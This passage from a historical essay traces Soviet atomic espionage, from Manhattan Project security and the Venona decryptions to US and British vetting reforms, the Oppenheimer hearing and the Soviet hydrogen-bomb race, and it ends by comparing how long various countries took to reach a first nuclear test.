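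The Army also had too many people to watch. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that about 200,000 people had worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, but that only a few hundred knew enough to give Moscow broad and important information. Security officers could not concentrate on those few hundred, because even the project's existence was secret and any employee might have revealed it to Germany or Japan. The officers also spent much of their effort on German, Italian and Japanese agents, since the Soviet Union was an ally.

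According to the FBI's file on Fuchs, the Army and the FBI agreed in April 1943 that the bureau would investigate people connected with the bomb only if military intelligence asked. In March 1944 the FBI asked about the British mission and received a list that included Fuchs, but the Army never asked the bureau to investigate him.

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943, under which the United States, Britain and Canada shared atomic work, did not specify how each country should clear its scientists. Groves relied on British officials' assurance that their security service had cleared everyone they sent. The Army did not ask what evidence supported this assurance, because Britain was a sovereign nation.

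The British government had known since 1941 that the Gestapo listed Fuchs as a communist, but it had no way to check. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, write that he was cleared despite concerns in MI5, the British security service, after Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. A Gestapo accusation against a refugee from Nazism was weak evidence, even though this one was true. An American inquiry might have uncovered the accusation, but Groves had cleared Oppenheimer despite a much thicker file and might well have accepted Fuchs too.

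The project's other protection was compartmentation, which limited people to the information they needed for their own work. It kept most of the workforce ignorant of the bomb, but scientists such as Fuchs learned about other groups' work at joint meetings. Andrews and colleagues describe how Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist at the Montreal laboratory, used a badge he had never handed in to visit friends at his former laboratory in Chicago. His friends let him "borrow" four micrograms of plutonium, although the Americans were officially keeping plutonium chemistry from Montreal. Goldschmidt was not a spy, but his visit shows that personal trust could override the rules.

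Good behaviour was no guide either. Fuchs and Pontecorvo both had a reputation for obeying security regulations scrupulously.

### Gouzenko's defection

Igor Gouzenko, the cipher clerk whose documents exposed Nunn May, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa on 5 September 1945. He had learned about a year earlier that Moscow meant to recall him, and when the recall was postponed, he used the time to collect 250 pages of evidence. A newspaper and the Canadian justice department turned him away. Soviet security men then ransacked his flat, and the local police put him in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Canada's leaders feared damaging relations with Moscow, but they agreed to question him and told the FBI within a week.

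Nunn May left Canada later that month to lecture in physics at King's College London. He confessed in February 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison that May. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, had quickly told Moscow what Gouzenko was revealing, which gave Soviet officers a chance to protect their other sources.

There were other hints of spying. In February 1947 the financier Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in talks on international atomic control, reportedly told the Joint Committee that Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that could only have come from secret information. But his account did not point to anyone in particular.

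### Venona and Fuchs's confession

The Venona cables supplied the missing names. Soviet clerks encrypted each cable by turning its words into numbers with a codebook, then adding random numbers from a page of a pad. The recipient subtracted the same numbers, using an identical page. If clerks use each page only once, nobody without the pad can recover the message, because every possible text of the same length fits the encrypted numbers equally well.

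But in 1942, Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages. When two messages used the same page, American codebreakers could subtract one from the other, which cancelled the random numbers and left the difference between the two coded texts. They could then slowly work out the texts from repeated phrases. They began studying the traffic in 1943, and in December 1946 they read a wartime message listing scientists on the bomb project.

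Cables from June to November 1944 described a source code-named "Rest", later "Charles", who had passed on papers from the British mission. In 1949 MI5 suspected both Fuchs and Peierls and intercepted their mail and telephone calls. The FBI identified Rest as Fuchs when it obtained from the AEC a copy of a paper that Rest had given to Soviet intelligence in June 1944, which Fuchs had written. The copy reached the FBI on 29 August 1949, by coincidence the day of the Soviet test.

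Investigators then found that they already had other leads to Fuchs. His name was in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom the police had arrested after Gouzenko's defection. It was also on a list of communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. Neither proved he was a spy, but together they justified a closer look.

The British government could not use the decrypted cables in court without revealing that the Allies could read them, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, questioned Fuchs several times from December 1949, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The police arrested him on 2 February. He pleaded guilty on 1 March, at a trial that lasted an hour and a half, and received a 14-year sentence.

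### From Gold to the Rosenbergs

The FBI wanted Fuchs to identify his American courier and immediately sent an agent to London, but British officials would not let the agent see Fuchs before the trial or during the appeal period. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, was outraged, and the bureau complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for Fuchs's contacts. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, replied that British law left him no choice. He added that a new interrogator might have ruined the trust that Skardon was rebuilding with Fuchs.

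FBI agents interviewed Fuchs between 20 May and 2 June 1950, and he identified photographs of Harry Gold. By then the FBI had traced Gold, using the cables and information from Fuchs and his sister, and Gold had confessed. Gold described a soldier he had met in Albuquerque, which led the FBI to David Greenglass in June. Greenglass implicated Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July and his wife, Ethel, in August.

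Gold received 30 years in prison and Greenglass 15. The Rosenbergs denied everything. A jury convicted them of conspiracy on 29 March 1951, and the government executed both on 19 June 1953.

The evidence against Ethel Rosenberg was much weaker than that against her husband. The military codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), summarised the relevant cables in a secret memorandum that August. According to one from November 1944, she knew about her husband's work but did not take part in it because of poor health. The jury never saw this cable. Greenglass testified that his sister had typed up his notes on the bomb, but decades later said he did not remember her doing so.

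### Why three Los Alamos and Oak Ridge spies avoided exposure

The AFSA memorandum claimed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic espionage ring. Yet the memorandum also described two further sources who were still free, Theodore Hall and his friend Saville Sax, who worked separately from Gold and Rosenberg. Hall was easier to identify than Fuchs because his full name appeared in a cable. But the FBI could not arrest him because its only evidence of his spying was the cables.

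Prosecutors therefore needed someone to confess or testify. Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass confessed, and each gave investigators evidence against the next person. FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax in March 1951, but neither admitted anything. Lona Cohen, who had collected papers from Hall in Albuquerque, could have testified against him, but she and her husband had disappeared from New York in June 1950.

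The US government kept Venona out of court to protect its secrecy, but Moscow already knew about it. William Weisband, a linguist who worked with the codebreakers, had told Soviet intelligence about their work, and Philby learned of it when he was posted to Washington in 1949. American officials suspected Weisband by 1950, but they did not know how much he had revealed, and they still had cables to decrypt.

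George Koval worked for the GRU, and the codebreakers read far less of its traffic than of the KGB's. He was back in Moscow by November 1948, according to a review of *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a book about him. The FBI began looking for him only in 1954, while investigating someone else, and its agents then questioned his former Army colleagues. Because Koval was out of reach, there could be no trial to make the case public. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* reports that Vladimir Putin named Koval in November 2007, when he posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation.

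Oscar Seborer stayed unknown to the public because the FBI was protecting its informant, Jack Childs, who told it about Seborer in 1954 and 1955. Childs and his brother Morris were reporting on the leaders of the American Communist Party and their dealings with Moscow. Klehr and Haynes explain that open inquiries about Seborer might have exposed Childs, so the FBI disguised some of its interviews as a search for missing relatives, using a letter from a worried cousin of Seborer's sister-in-law. The Childs brothers' operation continued until 1980. The FBI released the relevant pages in 2011, among tens of thousands of others, and Klehr and Haynes published the story in 2019.

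### Reforms before Fuchs's arrest

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of employees and contractors before they could see "restricted data", the legal category for secret atomic information. The new AEC then decided whether to clear them. It could let people the Army had already cleared keep their access while the FBI investigated.

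The AEC did not apply this procedure to foreign scientists. On 22 October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the AEC to clear Fuchs for a conference. The AEC did so on 7 November without asking the FBI to check his name, and he arrived four days later. When the FBI asked about this in February 1950, the AEC's general manager replied that the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones. The FBI then proposed that foreign governments supply a written report on each person and that the person fill in a questionnaire.

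Truman's loyalty programme covered the rest of the civil service. The Hatch Act of 1939 had already barred members of organisations that advocated overthrowing the government from federal jobs, but enforcement was poor. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, describes a wartime inquiry into several thousand complaints that led to only 36 dismissals. Many agencies treated a signed oath as proof of loyalty.

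Executive Order 9835 of March 1947 required a loyalty check on everyone entering or already holding a civilian job in the executive branch. Officials checked names against government files, and the FBI investigated if they found anything adverse. A departmental board then heard the case, and the employee could appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board. The test was whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal, which was hard to establish from associations alone.

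Seborer's case shows how slowly a security review could move. After the war he joined a Navy laboratory in Connecticut that studied underwater sound. In August 1949 its commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. Three weeks later a review board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation, and in April 1950 the laboratory decided he could stay. He moved to a Navy office in Washington, where he was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and resigned in June 1951. Investigators found his communist connections but no sign of spying.

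Britain acted at about the same time. A cabinet committee on subversion first met on 16 June 1947, according to the notes to *Britain's Cold War Security Purge* (1982). On 15 March 1948 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced a procedure for removing communists and fascists from secret work. Attlee restated the rule in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1951). The rule covered Communist Party members and anyone whose association with the party raised "legitimate doubts about his reliability". Officials could appeal to a panel of advisers, and departments tried to move people to other work before dismissing them.

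In *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*, reviewed under the same title by Gonzales (2026), the historian Daniel Lomas found that the 1948 announcement mainly made public a covert screening system that had existed since the war. Under this "negative vetting", officials checked a person's name against MI5's records and criminal files without telling the person, so they could find only what was already on file.

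Harwell had dismissed three researchers for communist connections by May 1948. Kassimeris and Price call them junior, but Hansard (1948) records that a principal scientific officer, a fairly senior grade, also lost his post there that April. Fuchs, a division head, kept his post. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, had reported concerns about Fuchs in late 1946, and MI5 had watched him for several months from January 1947 but found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with Soviet intelligence.

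### Reforms after 1950

Both governments tightened vetting further after Fuchs's arrest. Britain introduced positive vetting for the most sensitive posts in 1951 and announced it the following year. Officials had to fill in a questionnaire and name referees, and an investigator looked into their lives instead of relying on existing files. The checks covered politics and what Lomas calls "character defects", including debt, heavy drinking and homosexuality, which was then a crime between men.

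Historians disagree about what prompted positive vetting. Kassimeris and Price link it to the need to reassure Washington after the Fuchs case. Lomas sees it more as a British solution than a response to American pressure, and emphasises the flight of Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, another member of the Cambridge Five, to the Soviet Union in May 1951. Both explanations may be right, since officials began planning the change after Fuchs's arrest but adopted it only after Maclean and Burgess fled.

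In the United States, an Act of August 1950 let the heads of eleven agencies suspend employees immediately and dismiss them without outside review if national security required it. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of April 1953 extended this approach to the whole executive branch and replaced the loyalty programme. Employing a person now had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A department could act on drinking, sexual conduct or anything else that suggested unreliability, without having to find the person disloyal. Departments used the order to dismiss thousands of gay men and lesbians.

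The new criteria had little to do with the known atomic spies, nearly all of whom had acted from political conviction. They better fitted Maclean, whom the Foreign Office had brought home from Cairo in 1950 after a series of drunken episodes and then given another important post.

### The damage to cooperation with Britain

US–British atomic cooperation was already poor when police arrested Fuchs. Brown writes that the Quebec Agreement lost its force after the war. The 1946 Act then prohibited most exchanges of atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. An arrangement made in January 1948 allowed some exchanges, but Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, dates a breakdown in cooperation to that same year. The breakdown followed a dispute over whether the metallurgist Cyril Smith could discuss plutonium with British scientists.

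The Fuchs case prevented an early revival of the atomic partnership with Britain, which had already lapsed. After the Soviet test, American and British officials were negotiating a much closer combined programme. The talks collapsed after Fuchs's arrest, and Maclean's flight the next year confirmed American doubts about British security. Full cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958, after Congress amended the law.

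Britain had good reason to resent being singled out. Groves had chosen not to examine British clearances, the AEC had made the same choice in 1947, and three of the four known Los Alamos spies were American.

### Testing the reforms against the known spies

The table lists what would probably have happened if each measure had been in force when the spy applied for secret work. These are judgements, because clearance also depends on who reads the file and how badly they need the applicant.

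| Spy | What a check could have found | Most relevant measure | Probable result | When the spy lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenglass | Membership of the Young Communist League | FBI investigation, from 1947 | Stopped | 1946 |
| Koval | Years of living and studying in the Soviet Union | FBI investigation, from 1947 | Stopped | 1946 |
| Seborer | Communist brothers and sister | FBI investigation, from 1947 | Probably stopped, after a delay | 1946 |
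| Hall | Very little, as he was 18 when Los Alamos hired him | None | Probably not stopped | 1946, at Los Alamos |
| Nunn May | Secret communism before the war | Positive vetting, from 1951 | Perhaps stopped | 1945 |
| Fuchs | Communist friends and the Gestapo's accusation | Positive vetting, from 1951 | Probably stopped | 1950 |
| Maclean | Communism at university; later drinking | Positive vetting, from 1951 | Perhaps stopped | 1948, for atomic matters |

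The measures of 1946 to 1948 came too late to prevent any of the wartime spying. Beria had a detailed description of the implosion bomb by October 1945, more than a year before the FBI began investigating atomic workers. The new rules also did not stop Fuchs, the only one of these spies who still had secret technical information to pass on when they took effect. He got through MI5's surveillance, the AEC's clearance and the Harwell dismissals within about 16 months.

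FBI investigation would have worked best against Americans with a visible past. Koval, for example, had returned to the United States under his own name, and any investigator who asked where he had spent the 1930s would have found a long gap. His job at Oak Ridge carried a top-secret clearance, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Hall would have been the hardest to detect this way, because he had almost no past to investigate and decided to spy only after he arrived at Los Alamos.

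A strict rule against communist connections might have kept Greenglass, a machinist who was easy to replace, out of the Manhattan Project. It would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who was not a spy.

### Evidence that the reforms worked

In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that it knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946. It counted only three people with secret access who had definitely spied: Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass. It treated Pontecorvo as a special case and discussed several unproven cases.

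The committee's list of wartime spies left out Hall, Koval and Seborer. The committee did not know that Koval and Seborer had been spies, and it could not have named Hall without revealing a secret investigation. The claim about the years after 1946 may still be true, but these omissions show that an absence of known breaches is weak evidence that there were none.

Two cases after mid-1946 also weaken the claim. Fuchs was still a Soviet agent when he attended the Washington conference in November 1947 with access approved by the AEC. The committee counted his postwar spying as a breach of the British programme. Maclean handled the political side of atomic energy at the British embassy in Washington from January 1947 to August 1948, including talks on cooperation between the three countries. The foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that Maclean had had no access to confidential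 technical information (Hansard, 1951). But Maclean knew a good deal about Allied policy, and he fled a month after the committee published its report.

Soviet records partly support the claim. In 1947 the KGB complained that it had lost much of its atomic information because Hall, Greenglass and the source it called "Godsend" had moved to other jobs. Hall had gone to university and Greenglass into business when the wartime project shrank. None of the three left because of vetting. The KGB had also shut down many of its American networks in late 1945, after its courier Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI.

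Seborer withdrew his application to return to Los Alamos in 1947, which hints that the new system deterred people. He may have realised that an FBI investigation would turn up his communist relatives, but nobody knows why he withdrew.

Peter Hennessy, a historian of British government, had cited only 25 British civil servants dismissed on security grounds by the early 1980s. Lomas found that in 1967 alone, 233,000 negative-vetting cases led to the rejection of 2,373 serving officials and 3,790 applicants, about 2.6 per cent of the cases. Vetting therefore affected far more people than the dismissals suggested, but the figures do not show how many of those rejected would have betrayed secrets.

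Attlee was more candid than the committee. In June 1951, a member of Parliament asked him for an assurance that nobody else with secret information would do what Fuchs and Nunn May had done. He replied, "How on earth can anybody know that?" (Hansard, 1951).

### The costs and the Oppenheimer hearing

Vetting delayed work and kept out people who were probably harmless. One AEC regional office put about 700 cases on hold in the three years to mid-1953. Only 56 reached a formal hearing. Of those, the AEC cleared 28 people and refused 18, and the rest of the cases were unresolved or cancelled. The pressure to hurry continued. When the workforce for atomic tests in the Pacific grew faster than planned in 1953, a contractor sent many employees there before their clearances arrived, and officials extended the deadline for removing them.

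Congress also extended the checks to students whose work was unclassified. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1949) held hearings on whether to require FBI clearance for everyone applying for an AEC research fellowship, and Congress then imposed the requirement.

People who were cleared could still suffer. The AEC reinvestigated the physicist Edward Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and Physics Today's *Condon cleared* (1948) reported that all five commissioners had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. Politicians continued to attack him for years. AEC officials often could not test an accusation because the FBI refused to identify its sources, as Gregg Herken records in *Notes for Chapter Ten* of Brotherhood of the Bomb.

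On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, Britain's MI5 obtained warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists. Its officers heard Peierls's wife, Genia, ask him on the telephone whether he was in the same danger. She wrote to Fuchs in prison that even scientists' own friends would now suspect them. Kassimeris and Price find that the investigations harmed the careers of several of Fuchs's colleagues, including Peierls and Boris Davison.

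Oppenheimer was the most prominent person to lose a clearance. The AEC had reviewed his file in 1947 and let him continue as a senior adviser. William Borden, who had directed the Joint Committee's staff when it compiled the 1951 espionage report, wrote to Hoover in November 1953 that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while they examined the charge, and the AEC suspended his clearance that December.

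A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks in April and May 1954. Much of the evidence concerned communist associations that Groves had known about in 1943. The board also considered Oppenheimer's opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and a false story he had told Army security officers during the war about a Soviet attempt to obtain information. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony. Groves defended his wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer, but said he would not clear him under his reading of the 1946 Act.

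The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his clearance was due to expire. The government lost one of its most experienced advisers, and many scientists concluded that giving unwelcome advice could end their careers. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

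## The hydrogen bomb as a second race, 1946 to 1955

The Soviet Union tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955, about 37 months after the United States. For the atomic bomb, the gap had been just over 49 months. Moscow had a detailed description of the American atomic bomb almost four years before its own test, but nobody has shown that it had a working American design for a hydrogen bomb. Comparing the two races gives some idea of how much a stolen design helped, although the Soviet Union started the second race in a much stronger position.

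### The first American concept and why it failed

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which the nuclei of light atoms join. The fuel includes deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and sometimes tritium, a heavier and much rarer form. Fusion needs such extreme conditions that an atomic bomb has to start it. From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller promoted a design called the classical Super, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite part of a store of liquid deuterium and the reaction would spread through the rest. Adding deuterium would make the explosion larger, with no obvious limit.

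Within months of Truman's decision in January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the Super was unlikely to succeed. Starting the reaction would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and even then the fuel would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. Making tritium also meant making less plutonium. According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), a reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could instead have made enough plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

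The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who did many of these calculations, suggested in early 1951 that an atomic bomb could compress a separate store of fusion fuel. Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation to compress it. Their two-stage design became the basis of modern hydrogen bombs.

### What Fuchs passed on

Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. The next month he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent that included an early version of compression by radiation. Fuchs left for Britain in June, so he took no part in the calculations of 1950 or the breakthrough of 1951.

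The fullest account of what reached Moscow comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked at KB-11 since the 1950s and could use closed Russian archives. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, he writes that Soviet intelligence obtained its first concrete description of the Super in September 1945, but he does not name the source. On 28 September 1947 Fuchs met the Soviet intelligence officer Alexander Feklisov in London. Feklisov had ten questions, the first about the superbomb. Fuchs told him that Teller and Enrico Fermi had, in effect, proved by early 1946 that it would work. Feklisov was not a physicist and could report the technical details only roughly.

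On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed over documents describing the Super in detail, including the idea of compression by radiation. The documents did not prove that fusion would spread through the main body of fuel, which turned out to be one of the design's great weaknesses. Goncharov names Feklisov as the officer who received them. But De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, another intelligence veteran, told a conference in 1996 that he had collected them himself.

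Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a Russian translation on 20 April. They took it as evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and on 10 June the government issued two decrees. One ordered KB-11 to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The other gave the Academy's Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a theoretical group under Igor Tamm and required a separate room for one of its members, Andrei Sakharov.

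Tamm's group was not allowed to see the intelligence. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see some stolen measurements of a fusion reaction. Two officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. Tamm received them on 27 April. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar measurements 12 days earlier.

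### Whether the information helped or misled

American physicists began arguing in 1952, before either country had tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb, about whether Fuchs's information could have helped the Soviets build one. In a secret memorandum that May, Hans Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 American programme had been wrong, and that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that the early ideas could have led to the successful one, and he feared that Fuchs had disclosed compression by radiation.

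The argument was also about Oppenheimer's opposition to a crash programme. He and his allies might have thrown away an American lead if Teller was right, but they had been sensible to doubt the Super if Bethe was right.

Soviet records partly support both Bethe and Teller. Some of the best Soviet theorists worked on the Tube, the Soviet version of the Super, until they gave it up at the turn of 1954, nearly six years after Fuchs delivered his documents. Bethe was therefore right that the information did not contain a workable design and would waste Soviet effort. But Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, notes that Fuchs did pass on the idea of compression by radiation, as Teller feared, and later told the FBI that he hadn't. Soviet physicists, like Teller and Ulam before 1951, did not see its importance. The Soviet physicists treated the arrangement in Fuchs's documents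 as a backup because another way of igniting the Tube looked simpler, and they never analysed it.

The documents from Fuchs helped the Soviet program in a way that Bethe did not foresee. They led the government to create Sakharov's group, and in the autumn of 1948, while checking calculations for the Tube, Sakharov independently thought of a different bomb that alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium. He called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry.

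Hirsch and Mathews go too far in calling Fuchs's hydrogen-bomb secrets "worse than worthless". Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, conclude from declassified Soviet papers that the spies' information was of limited value and did not produce either of the Soviet designs that worked. Goncharov gives it more credit and thinks that by 1950 the Soviet Union had about as many useful ideas as the United States, thanks partly to intelligence and partly to its own physicists. The two judgements are compatible, since Fuchs's documents could prompt the Soviet government to start work and give its scientists more ideas to choose from without showing them how to build the bomb.

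### From the orders of 1950 to the two-stage tests

The Soviet government ordered development of a hydrogen bomb less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The table compares the main steps, with dates from Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* and from Hirsch and Mathews.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | 31 January 1950 | 26 February 1950 | Less than a month |
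| Two-stage design using radiation | March 1951 | March–April 1954 | About 3 years |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | About 37 months |
| First hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first |

The American test of 1 November 1952, code-named Mike, released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT. The experimental device was not usable as a weapon because the equipment that kept its fuel liquid brought its weight to about 80 tons.

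The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's Sloika on 12 August 1953, 14 months later than the government first planned. Four days before the test, the prime minister, Georgi Malenkov, had announced that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Sloika yielded about 400 kilotons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it.

American experts have usually denied that the Sloika was a true hydrogen bomb. A panel under Bethe studied its debris and concluded that it was a single-stage device in which fusion mainly boosted fission. Wellerstein and Geist point out that fusion supplied about 20 per cent of its energy, the same share as in Mike. But unlike the Sloika, a two-stage bomb could be made almost as powerful as its designers wanted. Soviet scientists spent nearly two more years on a larger version of the Sloika and never tested it. If the Sloika counts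 as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet lag was only nine months.

Soviet physicists were slow to reach the two-stage design. In a report of January 1949, Sakharov mentioned using an additional atomic charge to compress the Sloika, but he then left the idea for five years. In 1952 his colleague Viktor Davidenko began urging the theorists to consider two stages. Sakharov and Zeldovich sketched such a bomb in January 1954, but they had not yet realised that radiation could do the compressing.

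The United States tested a powerful new bomb, code-named Bravo, on 1 March 1954. According to Goncharov, reports of the explosion convinced the scientists at KB-11 that an effective design existed. Hiroshima had similarly shown Soviet scientists in 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built. The KB-11 scientists had just abandoned the Tube and knew the limits of the Sloika, so they concluded that the Americans must be using two stages. Within weeks they had worked out how to use radiation.

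The years spent on the Sloika then proved useful, because KB-11 already had methods for calculating fusion explosions and Soviet plants were making a solid fusion fuel that needed no refrigeration. The bomb tested on 22 November 1955 released energy equal to 1.6 million tons of TNT. Its designers had halved its force to protect people living near the test site.

### Whether fallout gave away the idea

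Hirsch and Mathews proposed another explanation for the Soviet success, that scientists had found the secret in the radioactive debris from Mike. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a two-stage bomb, strong compression exposes heavy nuclei to an enormous number of neutrons, and the nuclei absorb many of them at once.
2. This produces unusual heavy isotopes. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris.
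3. The debris spread around the world, so competent Soviet chemists could have collected it and inferred that the fuel had been compressed.
4. Three years later the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb. Bethe thought this was about as long as it would take to understand the clue and build a weapon.

In a similar case, Bethe said, British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, supplied by the United States. Before the Mike test, Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had worried that it would help the Soviet Union, and Bush had urged the secretary of state to postpone it. But Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether Soviet scientists had used debris from Mike, and Bethe told them he could not prove it.

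In *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), Khariton and two colleagues at KB-11, Viktor Adamskii and Yuri Smirnov, denied that fallout had given them the idea. The paper appeared in a Russian physics journal that had translated Hirsch and Mathews's article five years earlier in the hope of a reply. Khariton had led KB-11's scientific work from 1946 to 1992, so he was in a position to know, though he also had his laboratory's reputation to defend. Hirsch told the New York Times that Sakharov had denied it too, but had said that Soviet scientists took great interest in fallout (*Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted*, 1990).

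A top-secret report from Kurchatov's laboratory supports the denials. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the laboratory's work on debris from the American tests of spring 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet study of its kind. Soviet scientists first caught material from Mike in March 1953, four months after the explosion, and the amount they recorded was about a hundredth of what the laboratory considered necessary for a thorough isotopic analysis.

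Collecting debris was still difficult in 1954. Aircraft fitted with filters flew 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, and the radioactive clouds were about 100 times weaker than expected. The chemists wanted to know whether the bombs had used fusion, how much energy it had supplied, and which materials were in them, but their questions did not cover compression.

The order of events also suggests that Soviet scientists did not learn the secret from Mike's debris. Sakharov had thought of compressing the fuel with an atomic charge in 1949, so he could at most have learned from the debris that the Americans had made compression work. He and Zeldovich still did not understand the role of radiation in January 1954, 14 months after Mike. Bravo's debris is harder to rule out completely as a source, because Soviet aircraft began to detect radioactivity from that test after 20 March,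 just as the theorists were making their discovery. But the size of the explosion had already given them a reason to look for a two-stage design.

A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman instead attributes the Soviet hydrogen bomb to an unnamed spy at Los Alamos, but historians called the case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). In a serious security lapse in January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret hydrogen bomb document on a train, as the American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* (2019) recounts.

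Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the declassified papers to suggest that Soviet scientists had seen American designs. Even after developing their own two-stage bomb, the scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would probably have claimed credit if they could, because that would have discredited Sakharov, by then a prominent dissident.

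### What the shorter gap shows

The Soviet Union caught up about a year faster in the second race, without a working American design, but this does not prove that it could have managed without spies in the first. By November 1952 it had tested three atomic bombs and had the reactors, enrichment plants and experienced bomb laboratory that it had lacked in 1945. Reed and Kramish report that its uranium stock grew more than a thousandfold between 1945 and 1955, to 6,800 tonnes. The bomb laboratory, KB-11, also owed some of its experience to the spies, because it had started by copying an American bomb.

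The gap between tests also does not account for differences in when the two countries started. In the second race, they ordered development at almost the same time. The United States then took 33 months to test a two-stage bomb and the Soviet Union took 69, about twice as long. In the first race, the United States took 34 months and the Soviet Union 48, or 1.4 times as long. On this measure, the Soviet Union was faster relative to the United States when it had a stolen design. The comparison is rough because Teller had been working on the Super since 1942, and the Soviet government had first asked for a single-stage bomb, which it got in less than 42 months.

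Nearly all the Soviet delay came before the scientists found the right idea. The United States tested the Teller-Ulam design about 20 months after the report that set it out. The Soviet Union took 19 or 20 months from its own discovery to test a bomb that an aircraft could drop. A spy who had delivered the two-stage design in 1951 might therefore have saved much of three years, though perhaps not all, because the Soviet Union was still developing its fusion fuel. In the first race, by contrast, the last delay was the wait for plutonium, which an even better description of the American bomb could not have shortened.

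## How long other countries took to reach a first test

Eight countries have openly tested atomic bombs. Britain followed the Soviet Union in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, according to Wellerstein's encyclopedia article *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The first Soviet bomb copied an American one from stolen papers, so the other countries' times might show how long a bomb takes without such help, though it is hard to decide when each country began work.

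### Choosing a starting date

How long a country took to reach a first test depends on the starting date used, because a government usually pays for research before it decides to build a bomb and may not spend heavily until later still. The American project took 65 months from February 1940, when Roosevelt's uranium committee first spent money. It took 42 months from 19 January 1942, when Roosevelt authorised a plan to develop atomic weapons, and less than 31 months from that December, when he approved full-scale plants.

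Political scientists have tried to date every country's weapons programme by one rule. *Codebook and Data Notes* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) starts from the year in which a country's top leader authorised the programme or, for secretive states, the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path to a weapon into three stages. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Jacques Hymans, 2012) mostly adopts Singh and Way's dates and counts from the decision to pursue a bomb, leaving out exploratory research. *Knowing Machines* (1996), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, gives a third set of dates in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi.

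The table compares the three sets. The intervals are differences between calendar years, so they can be wrong by up to a year.

| Country | Start: Hymans | Start: Jo and Gartzke | Start: MacKenzie | First test | Years from start to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1942 | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1943 | 1945 | 1949 | 4 to 6 |
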